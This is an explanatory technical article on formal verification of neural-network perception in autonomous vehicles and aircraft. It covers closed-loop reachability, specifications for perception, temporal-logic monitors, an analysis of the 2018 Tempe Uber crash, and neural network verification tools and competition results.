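# Verifying learned perception in safety-critical autonomous systems with formal methods and dynamical-systems models

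## A camera, a neural network and a controller in one loop

Formal verification of learned perception is a field between computer science and control engineering. It aims to prove mathematically that a machine, such as a car, aircraft or robot, stays safe even though it relies on a neural network to interpret camera images. A camera takes pictures of the surroundings, a neural network (a program whose many numerical parameters an algorithm has fitted to example data) estimates from each picture where things are, and a controller steers or brakes according to that estimate. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance in ordinary cars already work in much this way. Although the network makes mistakes and nobody can write down in advance the right answer for every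 picture the camera might take, researchers still try to prove guarantees about the whole machine.

### The loop as a dynamical system

A dynamical system is a rule that determines the next state from the current one. The state, written s, consists of the few physical quantities that safety depends on, such as the distance to an obstacle and the speed. Mitra and colleagues divide the machine into four components, each of which is a function.

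- Camera: o = h(s, ξ). The state s and the outside conditions ξ together produce an image o.
- Perception component: ŝ = p(o). The neural network turns the image into an estimate ŝ of the state.
- Controller: u = c(ŝ). The estimate determines an action u, such as a steering angle or a braking force.
- Dynamics: s′ = f(s, u). The true state and the action determine the next state s′.

The Greek letter ξ (xi) covers everything that changes the image without belonging to the state: light, weather, other objects in view, dirt on the lens. Because of ξ, one position of an aircraft on a taxiway corresponds to a great many images. Substituting each equation into the next gives the whole loop in one line:

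s′ = f(s, c(p(h(s, ξ))))

Engineers call this a closed loop because the action changes the state and the state changes the next image. An error in ŝ changes where the vehicle moves, and the camera takes the next image from that position, so the error also affects later decisions.

### Two running examples

Much of the research uses the same two small problems. In one, an aircraft has to follow the centre line of a taxiway or runway. Its state consists of y, the sideways offset from the line in metres, and θ, the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, set the problem up for a Cessna 208B rolling at a constant 5 m/s, with a camera on the right wing and images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Over a short time Δt the state changes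 as follows:

y′ = y + v Δt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed, L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m), and φ is the steering angle. The controller computes φ = −0.74 ŷ − 0.44 θ̂, with the angles in degrees.

Suppose the aircraft points straight ahead but is 2 m to one side. With a correct estimate the controller sets φ to −1.48°, and one second of that steering turns the aircraft about 1.5° back towards the line. If the network returns an offset of zero for the same image, the steering angle is zero too, and the aircraft rolls on parallel to the line, still 2 m off. The safety property in words is that the aircraft never leaves the runway. As a formula:

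|yₜ| ≤ 10 m for every time step t

The other problem is emergency braking: a car approaches a stationary vehicle and has to stop in time. The state is the distance d and the speed v. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, use the equations d′ = d − v Δt and v′ = v − a Δt, where a is the deceleration and Δt is 0.05 seconds, so that the controller decides twenty times a second. Only the distance comes from the camera; the controller, itself a neural network, receives the true speed. The car must come to rest before the distance reaches zero:

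there is a step T with v_T ≤ 0, and dₜ > 0 for every t from 0 to T

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) split this property into two requirements. The car must reach a goal (standstill) and avoid an unsafe set (contact). They also read the braking strength from the published model, which gives 7.93 m/s² at full braking. At 20 m/s the car then needs v²/2a, about 25 m, to stop. A car that starts 10 m from the obstacle at that speed will hit it whatever the network estimates. A safety claim therefore has to specify a set of starting states. In the braking example, researchers divide distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into a grid and examine each cell separately.

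Studies of the taxiing example use different networks. Boeing's TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers per image. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses that network, with limits of 8 m on the offset and 35° on the heading error, and sorts the offset into five classes and the heading into three. The network in the study by Katz and colleagues takes grey images of 8 × 16 pixels, or 128 numbers per image, and its outputs stay continuous. A proof about the small network is therefore no evidence about the large one, and percentages from the two studies are not comparable.

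### What a proof covers

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every case the model covers. The procedure described in *Sciduction* (2012) takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property, and returns yes or no; some tools also return a certificate that others can check. Logicians write M ⊨ P for "the model M satisfies the property P". For a control system, the environment model closes the loop, and *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that writing it out makes the assumptions explicit.

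In both running examples the property concerns an unsafe set U, such as all states with |y| > 10 m. The natural object to compute is the reachable set Rₜ, which contains every state the system can be in at step t. It begins with the set I of starting states and grows by one application of the loop at a time:

R₀ = I

Rₜ₊₁ = { f(s, c(p(h(s, ξ)))) : s in Rₜ, ξ in Ξ }

The aircraft is safe up to step T if none of the sets R₀ to R_T contains a state in U. The car must also reach zero speed at some step.

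Ξ is the set of all outside conditions that the proof takes into account. Its counterpart in engineering practice is the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is intended to work, such as particular roads, weather and light. Because ξ can take any value in Ξ at every step, a successful proof holds for even the worst sequence of these conditions, including sequences that would never occur in practice. The proof guarantees nothing for conditions outside Ξ, which can be common. In 2026 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, was investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance software FSD (Full Self-Driving) fails to detect that poor visibility has degraded it and to warn the driver. In its information request to Tesla, NHTSA described glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common and listed nine crashes under investigation.

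Computing Rₜ exactly is usually impossible. Chen and Sankaranarayanan recall in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* that, for systems that switch between modes, the problem is undecidable (no algorithm can answer it in every case) with three or more state variables, even if every variable changes at a constant rate within each mode. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others.

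A single braking step shows where the surplus comes from. Suppose the distance is between 20 and 21 m, the speed is between 10 and 11 m/s, and the car brakes at 4 m/s². After 0.05 seconds, the distance is between 19.45 and 20.5 m and the speed is between 9.8 and 10.8 m/s. The simplest tool stores these two ranges as a rectangle. One corner of the rectangle combines 19.45 m with 9.8 m/s, which is impossible because a car at 19.45 m must have started at 11 m/s and would still be moving at 10.8 m/s. The next step starts from the whole rectangle, including the impossible corner, so the surplus accumulates. In an illustration by Cai and colleagues, the coarse method marks nine grid cells as reachable after two steps, while the true set would fit into fewer than three.

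A verification method is sound if it never declares a property proved when the model violates it. Over-approximation keeps a method sound because the larger set contains the true reachable set, so if the larger set does not intersect U, the true set does not either. If the larger set does intersect U, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may or may not include states the model can reach. The practical difficulty is keeping the over-approximation tight enough to prove properties that are true.

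### Proof and simulation

In simulation, by contrast, an engineer picks one starting state and one sequence of conditions, runs the loop, observes the outcome, and repeats this many times. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that this method works on full-scale systems, with the actual network and a detailed driving or flight simulator, whereas proofs at that scale are mostly infeasible. A simulated crash is also a concrete counterexample, which an over-approximation cannot provide.

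Random simulation can miss rare failures. Chen and Sankaranarayanan simulate a small system with four modes from 5,000 random starts, and only six of the runs enter one particular mode. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random runs miss a violation that a more exhaustive analysis finds quite easily. If 100 million independent runs all finish without a failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100 million. That bound holds for starts and conditions drawn in the same way as in the simulations, and it gives no assurance about any particular region of the state space. A sound proof covers every region, but only of the model. *Sciduction* notes that if the environment model is wrong, the verifier can miss a real fault and report that the system meets its specification.

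### Why the camera and the network resist

Of the four functions in the loop, the controller c and the dynamics f are the tractable ones. Engineers have long written equations of motion for vehicles, and since the early 1990s researchers have built tools that compute how whole sets of states evolve under such equations. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that these tools handle linear systems with more than a billion state variables, but only tens of variables when the dynamics are nonlinear. The taxiing and braking models have two state variables each. Controllers that receive a state estimate are also manageable, even when they are neural networks, because they generally consist of several fully connected layers, according to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026). In the 2023 round of the field's tool competition, the networks mostly had a few dozen neurons and at most six layers.

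Perception networks are far larger, some with billions of parameters. Mitra and colleagues judge that this rules out formal verification for most realistic, state-of-the-art ones. The size of their inputs is a separate difficulty. A common technique divides the input space into cells and bounds the network's output on each. Splitting the range of each input in half gives four cells for the two state variables in the taxiing example, but 2¹²⁸ cells, about 3 × 10³⁸, for the 128 pixels in the smallest taxiing image. A TaxiNet image has 216,000 numbers.

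Nobody has an equation for h, so faster computers would not remove the obstacle it poses. Katz and colleagues explain that verifying the taxiing network over its real inputs would require defining every array of pixels that looks like a runway. Cai and colleagues make the same point about requiring a network to recognise all images of a car 5 m ahead. Any driver understands that requirement, but the set of images it refers to depends on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road, and has no mathematical description.

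Allowing every possible array of pixels would avoid the need to describe the images. This would be sound, but it would include pure noise, for which the network might return almost any estimate, so hardly any safety property could be proved. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) warns more generally that if an environment model allows too much, verification produces so many spurious bug reports that it is useless in practice. The classic successes of formal verification, such as those with device drivers, avoided this problem because the interface between system and environment was well defined. Most methods for vision-based systems replace h, or h and p together, with something simpler, so their guarantees extend to the real vehicle only as far as the replacement is faithful.

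### Three questions to keep apart

People often use the word "reliable" without separating three questions: whether the network is right on this image, whether the vehicle is safe over this trip, and whether both will still be true next year. Answering yes to one of them does not settle the others.

Whether the network is right on an image depends on p at a single input, and checking this requires knowing the true state behind the image. Safety over a trip depends on all four functions and on the order in which errors arrive. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that TaxiNet's estimate of the offset is wrong by 1.185 m on average. The aircraft may still stay within its 8 m, because each new image gives the controller another chance to correct the course. In the braking example, a network that places the obstacle one metre too far away in every frame has a small error by most standards, but that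 error makes a car that would have stopped half a metre short hit the obstacle. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduces a toolkit for analysing such systems, treats safety over the trip as the primary question, on the grounds that a formal specification for perception alone is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to write.

The conditions ξ and the camera may change by next year. Workers may repaint the markings, a mechanic may fit a different lens, or the airline may start flying to an airport with concrete taxiways. The images would then be different, even with the same network and controller. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume in their analysis that the distribution of images stays fixed over time, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future research.

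## What it means for perception to be correct

To check whether the network is right on an image, we need a definition of "right". For many programs, this is easy to write. A sorting program, for example, is correct if its output contains the same entries as its input and no entry is larger than the one after it. A verifier can check the program against this definition for every possible list. We have no such definition for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can write a formula over pixel values that is true of exactly the images with a pedestrian in them, just as nobody can write one for the images of a car 5 m ahead. Such a formula would itself be a perfect detector, so there would be no need to train a network.

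The specification problem is that a proof needs a mathematically stated property, and the property people care about has not been stated that way. Often it is unsettled even in plain words. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) ask whether an image classifier should get every object right within range of the lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), or every object above a certain size in pixels. A carmaker and its supplier may well assume different answers. Engineers therefore verify or measure substitutes that they can write down, four of which are common.

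### Four substitutes

Average accuracy is the usual measure in machine learning. An engineer collects N images with known labels and computes the share that the network gets right:

accuracy = (number of images oᵢ with p(oᵢ) = labelᵢ) / N

For a numerical estimate, the counterpart of accuracy is the mean of |p(oᵢ) − sᵢ| over the test images. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images show an obstacle already within stopping distance. A network that misses the obstacle only in those 100 images is 99% accurate, but the car hits something. Another network has low accuracy because it misses every vehicle more than 200 m away, though these misses don't endanger a car that can stop in 25 m. *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* therefore replaces the ordinary confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each label, with metrics that account for distance to the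 object.

Local robustness concerns a single image o₀ and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at o₀ if no change of at most ε per pixel alters its output:

p(o) = p(o₀) for every image o that differs from o₀ by at most ε in each pixel

If the output is a number, robustness instead requires that it change by at most some δ. The definition does not involve the true state s. It uses the network's own output on o₀ as the reference, so nobody has to specify what the image shows. This makes the property attractive to verify (see "Proving properties of the network by itself") but also weak. A network that outputs "no obstacle" for every image is robust at every image, for any ε, and a car that relies on it never brakes. Robustness can also fail with little consequence. If an aircraft is exactly on the boundary between two of the five offset classes that Păsăreanu and colleagues use for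 TaxiNet, the slightest change to the image can change the class. The aircraft then steers a little more or less than before, and the next image allows a correction.

Bounded state error brings the true state back in. It requires

|p(h(s, ξ)) − s| ≤ β for every state s in a region S and all conditions ξ in Ξ

with a separate bound for each state variable if there are several. The car from the introduction that hits the obstacle because the network places it one metre too far away satisfies this property with β = 1 m. The taxiing controller supplies the reverse case, because it adds up the two weighted estimates and their errors can cancel. If the network returns an offset 4.4 m too large and a heading error 7.4° too small, the steering angle changes by −0.74 × 4.4 + 0.44 × 7.4 = 0. The estimate violates any sensible bound, and the aircraft does exactly what it would have done with perfect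 perception.

Task-level correctness drops the demand that ŝ resemble s and looks only at where the vehicle goes:

sₜ is not in U, for every start s₀ in I, every sequence of conditions in Ξ and every step t

The initial set I should contain only states from which the loop would stay safe if the estimate ŝ always equalled the true state s, so that any violation can be attributed to perception. This excludes the car that starts 10 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. An error then counts only if it can turn a safe run into an unsafe one.

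This property is the closest of the four to what people want, but its value depends on how well U is chosen, and it holds for only one controller. A network that keeps detecting obstacles on an empty road makes the car brake needlessly. This satisfies a property about avoiding the obstacle ahead, but a lorry following too closely may not be able to stop. The property can also fail because of a sequence in Ξ that no real driver would meet, such as dense fog and bright sun alternating twenty times a second. Because it is a property of the whole loop, a perception team cannot check it on its own component. Contracts, which a later section covers, are meant to address this problem.

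### Weighting errors by their consequences

Task-level correctness is binary, but during training an engineer needs to measure how much harm a particular error does in a particular state. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) compute such a measure in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* and use it to train networks.

The running example is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright using camera images. The rod is safe while it leans less than 45° (π/4 radians) to either side. Suppose it leans 0.2 radians to the right. If the network estimates 0.4, the controller pushes the rod back towards the vertical. If the network estimates 0, the controller applies no torque, although the rod is about to fall. Both errors are 0.2 radians, so the usual squared-error loss penalises them equally.

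To tell them apart, Corso and colleagues ignore the images and treat the error ε as the random quantity. In state s, the controller acts on s + ε, and the equations of motion give the next state. Later errors follow an assumed distribution, for instance one fitted to an existing network. Each run accumulates a cost, which for the pendulum is the angle from the vertical. The risk ρ(s, ε) summarises the distribution of future cost after error ε in state s. Raising a parameter α from 0 towards 1 makes this summary more cautious. At α = 0.9, ρ is the average cost over the worst tenth of outcomes, known as the conditional value at risk. Dynamic programming computes ρ on a grid of states and errors by repeatedly updating each state's cost distribution from those of its possible successors.

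The risk then enters training in two places. One is the loss function, the quantity that training minimises:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ ρ(s, ŝ − s)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The other is the choice of training images. Each state receives the weight

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

which is the gap between the worst error and no error. A state in which the rod will fall whatever the controller does has a high risk but a low weight, because good perception cannot save it. States with a high weight contribute more training images.

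On the pendulum, the new loss raised the mean time to failure from 234 to 492 steps, out of a maximum of 500. With only 50 training images, weighted sampling raised it from the 152 steps achieved with uniform sampling to the full 500 in every trial. A more realistic test involved an aircraft that has to detect another aircraft on camera and climb or descend to avoid it. Corso and colleagues simulated 1,000 encounters, each of which would end in a near mid-air collision (within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally) without an avoidance maneuver. Compared with the baseline network, weighted sampling reduced the number of near mid-air collisions by 33%, and both techniques together reduced it by 37%. The new loss alone helped only slightly, so nearly all of the gain came from training the network on more images of moments when there is just enough time left to escape.

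Corso and colleagues stress that these networks come without a proof and still need testing and validation. The risk numbers also depend on the given controller and the assumed error distribution. In the collision study, only missed aircraft affect the risk of collision, while false alarms just reduce efficiency. This assumption is reasonable for two aircraft on straight paths but much less so for a car in dense traffic. Finally, the method assumes that the current error depends only on the current state, which excludes perception that smooths its estimates over several frames.

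### Rules for a sequence of frames

Much of what people expect from perception concerns how its outputs change over time. The label on a cyclist should not switch to "pedestrian" and back within a tenth of a second, and a detected car should not jump across the image. Temporal logic can express these expectations, but accuracy, robustness and bounded error cannot, because they apply to one image at a time.

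In ordinary logic a statement is simply true or false. In temporal logic its truth can vary from frame to frame, and a few operators connect the frames:

- ○φ (next): φ holds in the next frame.
- □φ (always): φ holds in this frame and every later one.
- ◇φ (eventually): φ holds in this frame or some later one.
- φ U ψ (until): ψ holds now or in some later frame, and φ holds in every frame before that.

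(The U here is an operator, not the unsafe set.) The braking property from the introduction, that the car comes to rest before the distance reaches zero, becomes (d > 0) U (v ≤ 0 ∧ d > 0), where ∧ means "and". Operators can be nested, and their order matters. If q stands for "the object has the label cyclist", □◇q means that from any frame on, the label cyclist will occur again, while ◇□q means that from some frame on, the label is always cyclist. If the label flickers forever between cyclist and another label, only □◇q holds.

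Distance and speed have values in every frame, but an object detector outputs a varying number of objects, each with a class, a confidence and a bounding box (the rectangle around it in the image). Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that Signal Temporal Logic, a language widely used to specify how vehicles should behave, cannot directly express requirements on such output. *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic* (Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues, 2018) introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) to express them. TQTL can refer to the objects in a frame and compare their classes and confidences across frames. In an example from Skysong Innovations, which markets inventions from Arizona State University, if an object is labelled a cyclist with more than 70% confidence, that confidence must not fall below 60% in the next five frames.

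TQTL cannot describe regions. Hekmatnejad and colleagues add them in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which can intersect and unite boxes, measure their areas and work in three dimensions. An STPL formula can require that every three-dimensional box contain at least one lidar point, or that a detected car's box overlap with itself over three frames by at least 10% of its area. One of their longer formulas requires that if an object leaves the image on the right and reappears within the next second, it does so from the right.

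Their central example is the rule that an object keeps its class. With shorter variable names, the part of it that applies to objects with a class is

□ ∀a@x. ( C(a) > 0 → □ ∀b. ( (F − x ≥ 1 ∧ b = a) → C(a) = C(b) ) )

Read aloud from the left:

- □: in every frame,
- ∀a@x: for every object a in that frame, whose number we store in x,
- C(a) > 0 →: if a has a class (0 stands for "none yet"), then
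- □ ∀b: in every frame from here on, for every object b,
- F − x ≥ 1 ∧ b = a →: if the current frame F is at least one frame after x, and b carries the same identity number as a, then
- C(a) = C(b): the class a had in frame x equals the class b has now.

The remaining part of the rule allows an object without a class one second to acquire one.

A program checks the rule on a recording by going through the frames and objects in this order. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied the rule to six frames of street video from KITTI, a public driving dataset, with detections from the SqueezeDet network. The entries for object 2 are below.

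| Frame | Class | Confidence | Left and right edge of box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 0.75 | 479–690 |
| 1 | cyclist | 0.57 | 493–699 |
| 2 | pedestrian | 0.65 | 511–724 |
| 3 | cyclist | 0.59 | 493–705 |
| 4 | pedestrian | 0.80 | 551–658 |
| 5 | cyclist | 0.62 | 506–695 |

The program starts in frame 0 and stores the class cyclist. The class is still cyclist in frame 1 but changes to pedestrian in frame 2, so the last equality fails, and so does the whole formula. Skysong's example condition fails in frame 1, when the confidence drops from 0.75 to 0.57.

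The boxes show two different faults here. Between frames 1 and 2 the box hardly moves, so the network did relabel one object. In frame 4 the box is suddenly half as wide and fits a separate detection that was numbered 3 in the frame before, so the identity number has moved to another box. The rule depends on a tracker (software that follows objects from frame to frame) numbering objects correctly. In this example Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned the numbers by hand, and they note that some objects are not tracked properly. If the numbers are unreliable, one can match overlapping boxes instead, though this makes the formula longer. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also suggest relaxing the rule where it is too strict, for instance by requiring the right class in only four frames out of five.

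Checking arbitrary STPL formulas is PSPACE-hard, so in practice the computing time can become impractically long. The time grows only polynomially for formulas, such as the rule above, in which no stored frame or object reappears inside the scope of another stored frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues check recordings, while *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a runtime monitor, a tool that checks TQTL formulas and spatial extensions while the system runs. "Accuracy after deployment" discusses monitors of this kind.

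### What consistency leaves out

None of these checks needed ground truth, the correct answers that human annotators would otherwise have to supply for every frame. The checks can therefore also test the annotations. Hekmatnejad and colleagues treated KITTI's labels as a perception system's output and found inconsistencies there too.

However, the rule does not catch steady errors. A network that calls a pedestrian a cyclist in all six frames satisfies it. So does a network that detects nothing, because a statement about every detected object is true when there are none; Hekmatnejad and colleagues explicitly assume that the detector always detects objects. Steady errors can still be harmful. In the taxiing example, if the network always returns an offset 3 m below the true one, the controller steers the aircraft to ŷ = 0, where it rolls 3 m to one side of the centre line. The estimates are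 smooth from frame to frame, so comparing them does not reveal the error. A formula can compare estimates with ground truth where someone has recorded it, but the check then no longer avoids the need for ground truth.

The rule can also classify correct perception as an error. For example, when a cyclist gets off and pushes the bicycle, a good detector should change the label from "cyclist" to "pedestrian."

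### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, driving itself with an operator behind the wheel, struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 20 m/s (44 mph).

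| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, several changes | static, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's path |
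| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian for 5.6 seconds, but a rule in the software caused the harm. Whenever an object's class changed, the system ignored the object's recorded positions and predicted its path afresh. Without those positions, the system had no direction of travel for her, and it treated any object classed as "other" as stationary. When her class did persist for a moment, the system assigned her the typical goal of that class, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to follow the lane. It had no such goal for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It might have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

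The class rule from the previous pages failed 0.4 seconds after the first detection, when "vehicle" became "other". Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite this crash as a motivation for writing such rules. A monitor would have needed care, though. The NTSB's table describes the object at 5.2 seconds as new, and if a new object also receives a new identity number, the condition b = a never holds and the formula comes out true. A property closer to the cause of the harm is that an object must turn up where the system said it would:

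□ ∀a@x. □ ∀b. ( (b = a ∧ τ − x ≤ 2) → pos(b) ∈ Pred(a, τ − x) )

Here τ − x is the time since frame x, pos(b) is the current position of b, and Pred(a, t) is the region where the system predicted, in frame x, that a would be t seconds later. STPL has no built-in symbol for predictions, but its toolbox accepts user-defined functions. This property needs no human labels either, only later detections and object numbers that stay the same when the system reclassifies an object. The property would have been violated even if the system had classified her as a vehicle throughout, because it predicted that she would follow the lane and she was walking across it.

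A proof of per-image robustness would have excluded one kind of flicker. If a classifier is robust with radius ε at every input, and each input differs from the previous one by at most ε, the class cannot change. But the car travelled some 20 m between the scans at 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, so those inputs differed by far more than the small perturbations that robustness proofs allow, and a classifier can be robust at both and still assign them different classes. The image network's robustness would also have been irrelevant for most of the sequence, because the labels in the table did not come from the camera, and the pedestrian becomes visible in its recording only about two seconds before impact. Even if the label had stayed "bicycle" throughout, the predicted path would have been wrong.

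The effect of each wrong label depended on when it occurred. The system limited its own braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, stopping from 20 m/s takes about 42 m, leaving aside any processing delay. The car was about 48 m away 2.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would still have been in time. The system did predict a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when little more than 20 m remained. It then withheld braking for another second, as designed, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off. In Volvo's own simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants of the pedestrian's movement.

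The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It linked several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Perception was one of several things that went wrong. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to consider that a pedestrian may intend to cross at any point. In the company's simulation of the same evening, software from September 2018 classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version included several changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history.

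## Proving properties of the network by itself

Local robustness is the only one of the four substitutes for correctness that a program can check using just the network and an image. Even for the smallest taxiing image, there are far too many possible changes of at most ε per pixel to test one by one. A verifier therefore passes the whole set of changed images through the network at once and computes bounds on the output.

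### Bounds, layer by layer

A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, z = Wx + b, and then applies a nonlinear function to each sum. The usual choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Interval bound propagation uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network. If the inputs of a layer have midpoints m and can deviate from them by up to r, the layer's weighted sums have midpoints Wm + b and can deviate by up to |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs. The ReLU then acts on each bound separately. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), computing the bounds for an image takes only two passes through the network.

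The bounds can be loose, though. Consider a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives y in [0, 2]. But y equals |x|, which never exceeds 1. To reach 2, x would have to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second. This overestimate arises in the same way as the impossible corner in the braking example, because the method stores a range for each term but not how the terms are related.

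Linear bounds preserve the connection. On [−1, 1], the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1):

ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

Using this once for z = x and once for z = −x gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x's cancel, and neither term can be negative, so y lies in [0, 1], which is its exact range. A verifier can prove y ≤ 1.5 with the linear bound but not with intervals.

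If z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, ReLU(z) is bounded above by the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and below by any line αz with α between 0 and 1. Tools substitute these lines from the output back to the input and adjust each α to make the resulting bound as tight as possible. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is linear over the whole range, so the substitution loses no precision. The imprecision comes only from "unstable" neurons, whose input can be positive or negative, and a larger ε makes more neurons unstable.

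To prove that a classifier assigns the original class to every image in a set, the verifier computes a lower bound on that class's score minus each other class's score. If all these bounds are positive, the property holds.

### Splitting and exact encodings

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier can divide the problem. In the small example, it can treat x in [−1, 0] and x in [0, 1] separately. In each half, one of the two ReLUs is zero and the other is at most 1, so even interval arithmetic now gives y ≤ 1. This method, called branch and bound, computes bounds, splits the problem wherever they fail to prove the property, and repeats. For large networks, it is usually better to split on an unstable neuron, with one branch in which its input is positive and one in which it is negative. Once every neuron has a fixed sign, the network is a linear function and the bounds are exact. With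 k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ branches, so the method needs bounds good enough to prove the property on most branches without many further splits.

Alternatively, one can write the network as a system of constraints for a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program describes a = ReLU(z) with an extra variable t that may only be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u t, a ≤ z − l(1 − t)

The constraints force a = z when t = 1 and a = 0 when t = 0. The solver then searches for the largest possible y. If t could also take fractional values, the tightest upper bound on a in the example would be (z + 1)/2, the same line as before. Requiring t to be an integer makes the answer exact but also makes the search slow.

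Reluplex (2017) extends the simplex algorithm, a standard procedure for solving linear constraints. It starts without enforcing the ReLU relations, repairs violated ones one at a time, and splits on a neuron only if the repairs keep failing.

A verifier is complete if it always produces a proof or a counterexample, given enough time and memory. Branch and bound that splits on neurons, mixed-integer programming and Reluplex are complete for ReLU networks, while a single pass of interval or linear bounds is not.

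That time can be very long because the problem is NP-hard, which can be shown by encoding the logic puzzle 3-SAT as a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every such list, and most computer scientists believe there is none. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) equals 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. One output of the network adds up these values over all clauses. A second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables, which is zero only if every x is 0 or 1. The list has a solution if and only if some input makes both outputs zero, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

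### What the tools can do in 2026

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and networks in practice can be much easier to verify. The annual competition VNN-COMP measures how much easier, using problems that each consist of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on eight teams and 16 benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters; it solved 91% of the rest.

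The table gives the winner's results on five of the benchmarks.

| Task | Parameters | Time per problem | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft from five numbers (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photos, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photos, 10 classes, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
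| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photos, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 2017 Reluplex paper posed the verification problems for the aircraft networks. At the time, solving one took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems, each within two minutes.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table caused no trouble, though some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet more than a third of their problems remained open at ε = 1/255, which is one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. (Attention layers are hard to bound, a problem discussed again in "Modelling the camera to verify the whole loop".) The shares also depend on how the problems were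 chosen. The transformer benchmark excludes images that simple linear bounds could already verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample, so 123 out of 200 is not the chance that a proof succeeds on an ordinary image.

The traffic-sign row is the most discouraging for driving. These networks use only weights of +1 and −1 to save computing power, and the best one classifies 96% of German test signs correctly. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, for changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps, and α,β-CROWN refuted 36.

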